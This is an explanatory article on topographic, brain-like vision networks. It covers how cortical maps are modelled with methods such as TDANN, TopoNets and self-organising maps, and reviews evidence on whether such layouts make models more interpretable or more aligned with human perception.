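# Are brain-like vision models easier to interpret or better aligned with people?

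## What do "brain-like", "interpretable" and "aligned" mean for a vision model?

A brain-like vision model is an artificial neural network built or trained to resemble the visual system of humans and other primates. Most vision models are not deliberately brain-like. Their developers train them to label images correctly and accept whatever inner workings result. Still, artificial neurons go back to a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a brain cell as a switch that is either on or off, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Researchers now make networks more brain-like partly to explain the brain, and partly because they expect such networks to be easier to understand or to agree with people more often.

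### The ventral stream and its maps

Primates recognise objects with a chain of cortical areas called the ventral stream. In macaques the usual order is V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). The human chain is similar, and the human counterpart of IT is called ventral temporal cortex. Each neuron responds to one region of the visual field, its receptive field, and receptive fields get larger along the chain. *The functional neuroanatomy of face perception* (Grill-Spector, Weiner and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a face seen from about a metre away. A typical receptive field in V1 covers the corner of an eye, one in human V4 covers the eye and the top of the nose, and one in the last face region covers the whole face.

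Cortex is a sheet, and neighbouring neurons on it tend to respond to similar things. This arrangement, called topography, exists at several scales. In V1 of every mammal studied, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points of the visual field. Primates and cats also have a map of preferred edge angle laid over that one. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons along a vertical line through cat visual cortex prefer edges at the same angle; *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* gives the width of these columns as 0.2 to 0.7 mm. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes later imaging, which showed that the preferred angle changes smoothly across the surface and rotates around points called pinwheels. Rats and mice have no such map. Neurons in their V1 also prefer particular angles,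 but are mixed together like salt and pepper, with only slight clustering at very short range. A brain can therefore have neurons that prefer particular angles without arranging them in a map, and there are still several competing theories of why some species have one.

Further along the stream, some patches respond more strongly to one category than to others. Researchers find them by comparing responses to, for example, faces and objects using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain called voxels. In almost everyone, a region on the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces. Other regions respond more strongly to bodies, scenes or written words, but cars and shoes have no comparable region. The positions of these regions are surprisingly consistent from person to person. Grill-Spector and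 colleagues report that a 1 cm disc aligned with the tip of a particular groove in the right hemisphere covers about 80% of the voxels in one face region.

The broadest maps concern animacy and real-world size. Large zones of cortex respond more to animals, and neighboring zones respond more to inanimate things. Some zones respond more to things that are big in the world, such as tables and landmarks, and others to small ones, such as mugs, even when the pictures are the same size. The face, body and scene patches sit inside this larger pattern. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether the patches are separate modules or peaks in one continuous map of visual features. Doshi and Konkle (2023) support the continuous map in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*. They arranged the features of an ordinary recognition network on a grid so that similar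 ones lay close together. The resulting map had animacy and size zones with face and scene clusters, but it didn't reproduce every aspect of the brain's layout.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A neural network consists of layers of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights.

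In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small window of the layer below. Units are grouped into channels, and all units in a channel share the same weights, so each channel in effect slides one small filter over the whole image. Pooling merges neighbouring positions, so deeper units cover more of the image. Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, list the parallels with the ventral stream: successive stages, growing receptive fields, and early filters that resemble the edge detectors of V1 although nobody programmed them.

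A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. The tokens then exchange information through self-attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. One extra token, which doesn't represent a patch, collects the information used for the final answer.

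Both designs keep track of position in the picture. What they lack is any order among the hundreds of channels, or the hundreds of numbers in a token, that describe a single position. A little algebra shows why. Suppose one layer computes $h = \sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function applied to each unit, and the next computes $y = Vh$. Shuffle the units with a permutation matrix $P$ and shuffle the next layer's weights to match. Then

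$$V P^{T} \sigma(P W x) = V \sigma(W x),$$

and every output is the same as before. Channel 17 could swap places with channel 300 and nobody using the network would notice, so ordinary training does not favour an order in which neighbours are alike.

Weight sharing is a further obstacle for convolutional networks, as *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) points out. It copies the same detectors to every location, so laying the network out on a sheet produces repeating blocks rather than the smooth map found in cortex. When each location learned its own weights instead, the units' preferred angles were scattered in a salt-and-pepper pattern. A smooth map appeared when training also rewarded similar weights in neighbouring units. This is a topographic model, a network whose units have positions on a two-dimensional sheet and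 whose training makes neighbours behave alike.

### Brain-like

A vision model can be brain-like in its layout, its responses or its behaviour. Its layout is brain-like if its units form maps and patches like those in cortex. Its responses are brain-like if its activity tracks the activity neuroscientists record when an animal or a person views the same images, regardless of where the units are. Its behaviour is brain-like if it gives the same answers as people, including their wrong ones.

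Success at one of these is weak evidence for success at the others. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same pretrained model with and without a term that rewards smoothness across a sheet. The version with the term developed a cortex-like layout, with clusters for faces, scenes, objects and words. But the two versions predicted human fMRI responses about equally well. Across twelve regions of the ventral stream, their predictions differed significantly in only one, by no more than 0.005 in the correlation.

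Behaving like people is separate from matching their brain activity. Convolutional networks predict activity along the ventral stream fairly well, and they confuse similar categories to those people confuse. But Celeghin and colleagues note that the networks and people fail on different individual images. The networks also rely more on texture than people do, and their performance drops more when there is noise or the object is partly covered.

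### Interpretable

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) repeats Zachary Lipton's warning that many papers claim interpretability without defining it. For vision models, "interpretability" has two main uses, which require different tests.

In the first use, a network is interpretable if a person can say what its pieces stand for. This is hard because many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A monosemantic unit responds to only one. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units. A feature here is a pattern of activity across many units that stands for something in the image. Geometrically, it is a direction in the space of all possible activity. A layer of $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but when $n$ is large it has room for vastly more that are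 nearly at right angles. Features that seldom occur together can then share units with only a little interference. If this is right, a network can't be interpreted well by looking at one unit at a time.

Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. It turns an activity vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$ in which only a few entries are active, and rebuilds $x$ from $z$ as closely as it can. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature. *IRIS* (2026) describes the method as well established, first for language models and now for vision transformers. Naming a feature still involves some guesswork, because people usually do it by looking at the images that activate the feature most. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives an example of two features with similar top images. The experimenters could tell them apart only by altering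 the activity along each feature's direction and reconstructing the picture, which showed that one feature concerned the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

In the second use, a network is interpretable if a person can find the parts that cause an output. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activity, can show that a layer contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Activation patching tests for causes more directly. The experimenter copies the activity of chosen units from one image's run into another's and watches how the output changes. *From Edges to Depth* applied patching to a vision transformer's information about how far away things are. Interventions in the middle layers kept 76% of their effect one layer later, while the effect of those in early layers fell to under 5% within two layers.

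A network can become more interpretable in the second sense without improving in the first. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, patched the units most active for a given class. In a topographic transformer, this changed the output 2.79 times as much as patching random units did, compared with 1.68 times in an ordinary transformer. Their score for single-unit selectivity hardly changed, at 0.236 compared with 0.234.

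### Aligned

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) defines representational alignment as the degree to which a model's internal representations match those of people for the same stimuli. Nobody can inspect a person's representations directly, so researchers infer them from brain recordings or from people's judgements.

A second meaning is agreement with human judgements. It concerns only the model's outputs, such as whether the model gives the same labels as people, confuses the same categories, or rates the same pairs of images as similar. Agreement on similarity ratings is called human-similarity alignment. Two systems could agree on all three and still reach their answers through different internal processes.

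The third meaning, and the one most people in AI safety have in mind, is value alignment, which means acting in accordance with what people want or hold right. A model can see as people do without being aligned in this sense. A face recogniser that judged likeness exactly as people do would work as well for a stalker as for someone unlocking their own phone. The two may still be connected. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and machines must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. That would make shared concepts necessary for value alignment, but it leaves open how much more is needed. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) lists the link from representation to behaviour among the field's open problems.

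### Why likeness might help, and why it might not

People hope that brain-like models will be easier to interpret because the cortex is spatially organised, whereas the thousands of units in an ordinary network are in no order. A brain has far more neurons, yet a neuroscientist who finds the face patch in one volunteer can predict roughly where it will lie in the next. Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025) say in *Topoformer* that spatial organisation makes the brain "more naïvely interpretable" than deep networks, and they built language models with maps for that reason. If neighbouring units do related work, a person can name, switch off or drive a whole patch of them. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) gave the neurons in small networks positions and penalised long connections, and found readable modules on simple tasks. In a model by AlKhamissi and colleagues, suppressing or driving a cluster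 selectively impaired or biased the model's perception, much as interventions do in human patients. The model also led them to clusters for animals and natural landscapes, which they then confirmed in human data.

Neuroscientists do not understand cortex very well either. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, retested the animacy and size maps on three volunteers who saw 720 kinds of object. The animacy map held up, but the size map was more fragmented than earlier work had suggested. They then tested fifteen properties that might describe how the cortex is organized, including heaviness, naturalness and the ability to move. All fifteen gave smooth maps, and none dominated throughout. In the face and body regions, the ability to move explained more than animacy did. Even after decades of work, it can be hard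 to say which property a clearly visible map represents.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely. It had 3,510 transistors and ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and are not specific to any game, so even with complete access to the chip, the removals did not show what the transistors compute. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing a larger piece, such as the whole graphics chip, might separate functions roughly, and a patch in a topographic model is more like such a piece than like one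 transistor. Their objection therefore applies less to finding the parts that cause an output than to explaining what those parts compute.

The hope for alignment rests on how learning from examples works. A learner that has seen three photographs of an unfamiliar tool must decide what else to call by the same name, and it extends the name to whatever it treats as similar. For a broad family of learners this is exact. Their prediction for a new image $x$ is

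$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, k(x, x_i),$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two images as the system represents them, the $x_i$ are the examples, and the weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the examples' labels and their similarities to one another. Two systems with the same $k$, the same learning rule and the same examples will make the same predictions, mistakes included. A person could then foresee where the model would go wrong by asking where people go wrong. And so far as human representations are accurate, a model that shares them should need fewer examples.

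The argument is valid, but it requires identical similarities across every image that matters. Real models match people only partly, and the match is measured only on the images researchers chose to test. A partial match may not bring a partial benefit. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* finds a U-shaped relation, in which models that are very like people and models that are very unlike them both learn from few examples better than models in between. Making a model more human-like can therefore make it worse at few-shot learning. A cortex-like layout adds no support to the argument, because moving the units around on a sheet doesn't change any value of $k$.

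## How is a cortex-like layout built into a network?

Researchers can give a network a cortex-like layout either after training or during it. They can fit a map to the features of a trained network without changing them. Or they can train the network with a topographic loss, a term that rewards similarity between neighbouring units. This loss can change the features as well as their arrangement, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

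### Fitting a map to a trained network

A self-organising map is a grid of units fitted to a set of data so that neighbouring units represent similar data. Doshi and Konkle fitted one to the layer just before the output of AlexNet, an early convolutional network for recognising objects. That layer represents each image as 4,096 numbers, so each image is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The map had 400 units in a 20 × 20 grid, and each unit also had a location in that space, called its tuning vector.

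Doshi and Konkle started with the grid lying flat along the two directions in which the images varied most. They then ran 50,000 photographs through AlexNet. For each photograph $x$ they found the map unit with the nearest tuning vector, and moved that unit and its neighbours on the grid towards $x$:

$$m_j \leftarrow m_j + L \, e^{-D_j^2 / 2\sigma^2} (x - m_j)$$

Here $m_j$ is the tuning vector of unit $j$, $D_j$ is its distance on the grid from the best-matching unit, and $L$ sets the size of the step. They made 100 passes through the photographs. The radius $\sigma$ began at 10 units, half the width of the grid, and shrank with each pass. Early passes therefore changed large parts of the grid together and set the broad arrangement, while later ones adjusted small areas.

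The map is a new set of 400 units that summarises AlexNet's 4,096 units without moving them or changing the network's weights. It can only show similarities that AlexNet had already learned. When Doshi and Konkle fitted a map to an untrained AlexNet or to raw pixels, the animacy and size zones did not appear. They did appear with "texforms", distorted pictures that keep an object's texture and rough form but that people can't recognise. The animacy maps for texforms and for the original pictures correlated at 0.93, and the size maps at 0.85. A zone labelled "animals" may actually respond to the textures and rough shapes that animals tend to have.

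### Rewarding similar responses

*A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex* (Margalit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the topographic deep artificial neural network, or TDANN. It is based on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network. Almost every convolutional layer has its own sheet, on which each of its units has a position. The sheets' sizes are based on measurements of human cortex, and the sheet for the layer that stands in for V1 covers 13 square centimetres.

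The topographic loss looks at one neighbourhood of a sheet at a time. For each pair of units in it, $r$ is the correlation between their responses to a batch of images, and $D = 1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} = 1 - \text{Corr}(r, D).$$

The TDANN's loss is 0 when the correlation $r$ between units falls with distance exactly in step with $D$, and 1 when $r$ is unrelated to distance. An earlier loss required $r$ to be as close as possible to $D$ itself. On small sheets, where all distances are short, a network could do that only if nearly all its units responded alike. The TDANN's loss depends on how $r$ changes with distance rather than on its absolute level, so it works on sheets of any size.

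Training minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.25$. The task needs no labels. The network learns to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same photograph, and different descriptions to different photographs.

Weight sharing gets in the way here too, because with most arrangements of the units it stops the sheet from becoming smooth everywhere at once. Margalit and colleagues therefore worked out suitable positions in advance:

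1. They trained the network on the task alone.
2. They placed its units so that those responding to nearby parts of the picture lay close together.
3. They picked a random neighbourhood, swapped two random units, and undid the swap if it raised the topographic loss for a set of striped images. They tried 500 swaps in a neighbourhood before picking another, and did this 10,000 times.
4. They fixed the positions for good.
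5. They reset all the weights to random values.
6. They trained the network again, this time with both losses.

The swaps in step 3 changed only the units' coordinates, so the network still gave exactly the same outputs after five million attempted swaps. Its features could change only in step 6, when the topographic loss acted on the weights.

### Rewarding similar weights

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, compare units by their incoming weights instead of their responses. For a layer with $o$ units and $i$ inputs, they reshape the $o \times i$ weight matrix into a sheet $C$ with height $h$, width $w$ and depth $i$, where $h \times w = o$. Each point on the sheet is one unit, and the $i$ numbers at that point are its incoming weights. In a convolutional layer, each point is a whole channel, so the sheet arranges the channels but doesn't map the visual field.

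They then blur the sheet, by shrinking it threefold in each direction and enlarging it again, to get $C'$. The topographic loss is minus the mean cosine similarity between the maps that make up $C$ and their blurred versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}} = -\operatorname{mean}_k \, \cos(C_k, C'_k), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \tau \mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}.$$

Here $C_k$ is the $k$-th map, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Blurring hardly changes a smooth sheet, so the similarity stays near 1. In a jumbled sheet, blurring averages away the differences between neighbours, so the similarity drops. The factor $\tau$ weights smoothness relative to the task. The same loss works for convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models, and Deb and colleagues report an overhead of 1–2%.

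Rearranging units can lower such a loss without changing what the network computes. Suppose four units in a row each have one incoming weight: 1, 0, 1, 0. The squared differences between neighbours add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Swapping the two middle units changes the order to 1, 1, 0, 0 and the sum to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The second order also changes less under blurring. If the blur averages the units in pairs, 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original, while 1, 1, 0, 0 stays the same and has a similarity of 1. The network's output is the same for every image as long as the next layer's weights move with the units.

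Rearranging the units can make the sheet only so smooth, though. If each unit has a second incoming weight, so that the four units are (1,1), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0), the sum is 4, and no order brings it below 3 because any two units differ by at least 1. Real units have hundreds or thousands of incoming weights, and an order that suits some of them is wrong for others. To make the sheet any smoother, training has to change the weights themselves. In the one-weight example, changing the weights to 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0 reduces the sum to ⅓, but it also changes what the units compute. Making all four units identical would reduce the sum to 0, but together they would carry no more information than one unit.

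### When training changes the features

Effective dimensionality can reveal that training has changed more than the order of the units. It is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies from image to image. To compute it, researchers record the responses of all the units to many images and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of their covariance matrix, which are the amounts of variance along its main directions. Then

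$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Four units that vary equally and independently have an effective dimensionality of 4. If they form two pairs of identical units, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the effective dimensionality is 16/8 = 2. Reordering the units doesn't change the eigenvalues, so it can't explain a drop in effective dimensionality.

Topographic training lowers a network's effective dimensionality. In the TDANN layer that stands in for human ventral temporal cortex, Margalit and colleagues found a value of 13.2, compared with 27.8 in the same network trained without the topographic loss. The human data averaged 16.7. The training task mattered even more. Networks trained on category labels had values of 76.8 without the topographic loss and 42.7 with it.

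Margalit and colleagues also paired single units with single voxels. The TDANN's units matched their voxels better than units from networks without the topographic loss. Predictions from weighted mixtures of many units were about equally good with and without the loss.

Topographic networks also tend to be less accurate, so the fall in dimensionality could have resulted from poorer learning. Deb and colleagues tested this by training networks at several values of $\tau$. They measured smoothness as the gap between the highest and lowest correlations in a plot of unit similarity against distance. In both vision and language models, smoother networks had lower effective dimensionality, while accuracy was not significantly related to dimensionality. The lack of a significant correlation with accuracy would be weak evidence by itself, because there were only about ten vision networks, but dimensionality's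 correlation with smoothness also differed significantly from its correlation with accuracy.

### What a layout costs

Deb and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 3% for a TopoNet and 6% for the TDANN, with the topographic loss applied in similar places in both networks. They compared each model with its own baseline because the TopoNet learned from labels and the TDANN did not. In their own tests of the TDANN, Margalit and colleagues report a median accuracy of 43.9%, compared with 48.5% without the topographic loss, a gap of 4.6 percentage points.

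Accuracy fell much more at stronger settings, dropping by 25% at $\tau = 50$, the highest value Deb and colleagues tried. They report a 41% drop for LLCNN-G, an earlier topographic network. A 50-layer TopoNet with $\tau = 1$ was about as accurate as an ordinary 18-layer network, so the layout cancelled roughly the accuracy gain expected from the extra layers. However, TopoNets lost less accuracy than ordinary networks when Deb and colleagues pruned them by setting the smallest weights to zero.

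A stronger spatial loss doesn't always give a more brain-like layout. In the TDANN, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of that loss, the maps were absent at $\alpha = 0$, clear at intermediate values, and worse at high ones. In several separate comparisons, the model matched monkey and human cortex best when $\alpha$ was between 0.1 and 0.25.

### Similar weights or similar responses?

Comparing the TDANN with TopoNets can't show whether it is better to reward similar responses or similar weights, because the two models differ in too many other ways. Truong and Hasson (2026), in *Beyond topography*, compared the two rewards in otherwise identical networks. They arranged the units of one late layer in a grid and rewarded each unit for resembling its immediate neighbours, either in its incoming weights or in its responses. They trained small networks from scratch on handwritten digits or small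 colour photographs, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, ResNet-34, on photographs from 100 categories.

The topographic layout barely reduced accuracy. On the small photographs, accuracy fell by up to 2%, with the larger losses under weight similarity. On digits, the networks with the weakest settings slightly outperformed the ordinary one. The ResNet-34 networks scored almost the same, with 89.2% for the ordinary version, 88.9–89.0% for response similarity and 89.3% for weight similarity. The topographic versions took longer to train. Only one layer in these networks was topographic, which may be why they lost less accuracy than TopoNets or the TDANN.

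The effect on robustness depended on the kind of disturbance:

- When Truong and Hasson added noise to the weights of the final classifier, the networks trained for weight similarity lost the least accuracy. This was true for digits, small photographs and ResNet-34.
- When they added noise to the images, response similarity usually did best on digits and small photographs. In ResNet-34 both losses helped against some kinds of noise and against a mask over the centre of the picture, but the ordinary network coped best with random black and white pixels at four of the five levels.
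- They also attacked ResNet-34 with small changes to the image, computed to make it give the wrong answer. Of 100 typical images, 25% resisted every strength they tried in the ordinary network, 29–36% under response similarity and 40–50% under weight similarity. Among the images that did give way, about the same strength was enough in every network.

The layouts differed more than the accuracies. Under weight similarity, units with correlated responses lay close together, as they do in cortex. Under response similarity, nearly every unit in the ResNet-34 grid correlated strongly with every other, so there were no local clusters. Training had made neighbours similar through a shortcut, by making all the units rise and fall together from one image to the next. The TDANN's loss doesn't reward this shortcut, because it requires nearby units to be more alike than distant ones.

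The shortcut also affects effective dimensionality. Under the weaker response-similarity setting it was 1.03, compared with 52.93 in the ordinary network, as if the layer's activity varied in only one way. When Truong and Hasson rescaled each image's activity to the same overall size, which removed the shared rise and fall, the figure went back up to 49.19. The layer had therefore kept nearly all its variety, but one large shared signal had masked it. Under weight similarity, effective dimensionality was 38.07 at the weaker setting and 21.18 at the stronger, and rescaling made little difference, so those layers had become simpler. Without the same check, a low figure for another topographic network could reflect either a large shared signal or a simpler layer.

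Truong and Hasson caution that their results may not carry over to other losses on weights. Their loss penalises any difference between neighbours' weights, whereas a cosine loss ignores differences in overall size.

### Which cortical maps appear

The topographic loss makes the TDANN's layout more like that of V1. The preferred edge angles change smoothly across the sheet, with a smoothness score between 0.64 and 0.83 in different training runs, compared with 0.68 in macaques. The sheet also has smooth maps for colour and for the fineness of stripes, and it has pinwheels at a density of 2.0 to 2.3, compared with about 3.1 in macaque V1. But the loss makes the tuning of single units less like V1. Only 20–31% of units are sharply tuned to an angle, compared with 35–50% in the network without the loss and 45% of neurons in macaque V1.

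In the later layer, the TDANN has patches for faces, bodies, places and written characters, and their number and size do not differ significantly from those in human cortex. Face and body patches overlap, as they do in people. But the TDANN also has patches for objects, which the human data lack, and one large place patch with face patches on either side, which people do not have. When Margalit and colleagues trained the network with category labels and kept $\alpha$ at 0.25, the patches disappeared. Labels do not always have this effect, since TopoNets learned from them and still developed regions for faces, bodies and scenes.

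Doshi and Konkle's self-organising map differed from human cortex in other ways. Cortex has three broad zones, for big objects, small objects and animals of any size, but the map had four because it separated big animals from small ones. It also had a cluster for cars, which the brain lacks, and no separate cluster for bodies. AlexNet's features already contained the four-way split, so a better method of arranging them would not have removed it.

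Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, found a map that the TDANN lacks. They analysed brain scans of 18 people who had looked at faces, bodies, hands and three kinds of object, matched for shape and orientation: tools, such as hammers; graspable objects that aren't used as tools, such as glasses; and things too large to grasp, such as beds. On the outer side of the left hemisphere, the regions for bodies, hands, tools and other graspable objects lay in that order across the cortex, each partly overlapping the next. The hand and tool regions overlapped even though tools aren't part of the body. People use both hands and tools to act on other things.

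Cortinovis and colleagues showed the same images to five TDANNs trained from different random starting weights. All five separated body parts from objects, but the units for hands overlapped with those for tools no more than with those for other graspable objects. The units most selective for tools responded about as strongly to glasses and beds.

The TDANN models the ventral stream, and this gradient lies outside it, which partly explains the failure. But the TDANN also failed to reproduce a gradient within the ventral regions, where responses were strongest to large objects and weakest to tools. The features are also a problem, because a topographic loss can't arrange units by a property that the features don't carry. When Cortinovis and colleagues compared how similarly each network represented different categories, similarity in action did not significantly explain the pattern in any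 layer of the TDANN or of two ordinary networks, one of which had been trained to recognise actions in video. A narrower measure, whether body parts resembled graspable objects more than large ones, showed a small effect, but only in the first four layers of the ordinary networks. Cortinovis and colleagues suggest that networks may need to learn by handling objects, as people do, although hands and tools might also lie close together in cortex because people often see them together.

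### One sheet for several senses

The TDANN and the vision TopoNets have a separate sheet for each layer and process only images. Topo-Omni, the 2026 model by AlKhamissi and colleagues, puts vision, hearing and language on one continuous sheet. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a pretrained model that takes in video, sound and text. After each layer they added a learned projection that maps the layer's activity onto part of the sheet and back. The vision and hearing areas lie side by side, with the language area above both. The topographic loss again compares correlation with distance, but a neighbourhood can include units from several layers.

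The vision area developed smooth maps of the visual field and clusters for several visual categories. The hearing area developed clusters for speech and voices, and a map of sound frequency. The language area had clusters for meaningful sentences, demanding arithmetic and reasoning about what other people believe. The preferences were often mild. For example, the face cluster responded more strongly to faces than to other things by about a third of a standard deviation ($d'$ = 0.36). The sheet had no clear pinwheels, and it does not reproduce the two hemispheres or the exact positions of brain regions.

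Adding the layout did not measurably reduce performance. On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sounds and text, Topo-Omni scored 43.78%, compared with 43.70% for the same model fine-tuned without the topographic loss. However, Topo-Omni was fine-tuned to reproduce the original model's outputs on only about 4,500 videos, which kept its abilities close to the original's. The projections also make a layout easier to add, because they can mix units on the way to the sheet and undo the mixing on the way back. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not tested whether a similar layout would emerge in a model trained from scratch.

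## Are topographic models easier to understand?

Understanding a network can mean finding which parts produce an output, or knowing what each part stands for. Topographic training may help a little with finding those parts. In the most direct test so far, it did not change how selective single units were.

### The direct test

Ranka and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 12 blocks, ViT-S/16, on ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes. They arranged 384 units in a 16 × 24 grid and penalised differences between the incoming weights of neighbours:

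$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over all pairs of adjacent units. They set $\alpha$ to 0, 0.1 or 1 and trained three networks at each setting from different random starting weights.

Ranka and colleagues call this penalty TopoLoss, but it differs from the TopoNets loss of the same name. Halving every weight would cut this penalty to a quarter but leave the TopoNets loss unchanged. Ranka and colleagues also smoothed a different part of the transformer, the projection that ends each attention step. For TopoNets, Deb and colleagues smoothed the last layer of the small network that follows that step. The results from Ranka and colleagues may therefore not hold for TopoNets.

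They tested three hypotheses about topographic training:

- Single units respond to fewer classes.
- A sparse autoencoder needs fewer active features to describe the network's activity, which would suggest less superposition.
- The units most active for a class have more influence on the output.

| Strength of the loss ($\alpha$) | Accuracy | Selectivity of single units | Patching ratio | Mean grid distance between the patched units | Active features |
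|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 0.234 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 1,274 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 0.235 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 1,306 |
| 1 | 59.6% | 0.236 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 1,134 |

### Selectivity of single units

To score a unit's selectivity, Ranka and colleagues recorded its activity for 5,000 photographs from outside the training set. If $p_c$ is the share of that activity that goes to class $c$, the score is

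$$M = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all 100 classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The averages, 0.234 and 0.236, both match the score of a unit that responds equally to 34 classes and ignores the other 66. The share of units scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, but in a layer of 384 units that means from one unit to three.

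A unit can score low without being polysemantic. For example, a unit that detected only fur would score low because it would respond to dozens of animal classes. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that classes may be too coarse to measure selectivity for textures and parts of objects. Their result rules out a large gain in class selectivity, but some units could have become clearer in ways the score doesn't measure.

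A penalty of this kind may also bring little improvement, because it can favour units that respond to more than one feature. Suppose four units in a row each have two incoming weights, one from a face detector and one from a wheel detector. If two units respond only to faces and two only to wheels, the weights are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and the squared differences between neighbours add up to 2. If the row changes gradually, the weights are (1, 0), (⅔, ⅓), (⅓, ⅔) and (0, 1), and the sum is only ⅔. The penalty therefore favours the gradual row, whose two middle units respond to both faces and wheels.

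Smoothness can therefore favour polysemantic units where one region of the sheet shades into the next. The task loss may counteract this, but it doesn't require each unit to have one meaning either. The TDANN's V1-like layer is consistent with this account, since fewer of its units were sharply tuned to an angle than in the same network without the topographic loss.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests what units do to the output, whatever they respond to. For each of 20 randomly chosen classes, Ranka and colleagues proceeded as follows:

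1. They found the 16 units that were most active for images of the class.
2. They ran the network on an image of the class and stored the activity of those units.
3. They ran it on an image from another class, overwriting the same 16 units with the stored activity.
4. They measured how far this moved the logit, which is the score the network gives a class before it turns scores into probabilities.
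5. They did the same with 16 random units and divided the first movement by the second.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the most active units had no more influence than random ones. The ratio averaged 1.68 in ordinary networks and 2.79 in networks with the topographic loss at full strength. The three full-strength networks individually averaged 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, all well above the ordinary average.

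The headline figure of $p < 0.0001$ overstates the statistical support because it treats 20 classes in each of three networks as 60 independent results. All 20 classes in a network share its weights, so one network with unusually influential units could raise 20 ratios at once. A test on the averages of the three networks gave $p = 0.082$, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A test on only three networks could easily miss a real effect, so the effect is plausible but needs testing on more networks.

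The map is a less plausible cause of the effect. Ranka and colleagues call the 16 units a "topographic cluster", but they chose them by activity, not position. At full strength, the units were 9.95 grid steps apart on average, 6.1% closer than in ordinary networks. Randomly chosen units would average 10.62 steps apart, and units in a compact 4 × 4 block would average 2.14. The chosen units' spacing was therefore only about 8% of the way from random to a compact block.

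At the weaker setting, $\alpha = 0.1$, the ratio rose to 2.27, more than half of the full gain, but the units were not detectably closer together than in ordinary networks ($p = 0.66$). Something other than clustering must account for that part of the gain.

One possible explanation is that the penalty makes units more alike wherever they are, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. If each of 16 units moves the logit by 0.1, the total is typically about 0.4 when they push in random directions, but 1.6 when they all push the same way. Another is that activity becomes concentrated in fewer, stronger units, which would have more influence than random units in any network. The ratio could also rise because random units lose influence. Ranka and colleagues give the top and bottom of the ratio separately only for full-strength networks, so we can't rule out this last possibility from their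 figures.

Patching an actual square block of the sheet would help, as would comparing the chosen units with equally active random units.

Ranka and colleagues also call the units "causally sufficient" for a class, which is too strong. They report the actual logit changes for only one class, where patching moved the logit by 0.9 to 1.3. Their measure treats a fall in the logit the same as a rise. Even if the logit rose, the odds of that class against any other were multiplied by between 2.5 and 3.6, which might not be enough to change the network's answer.

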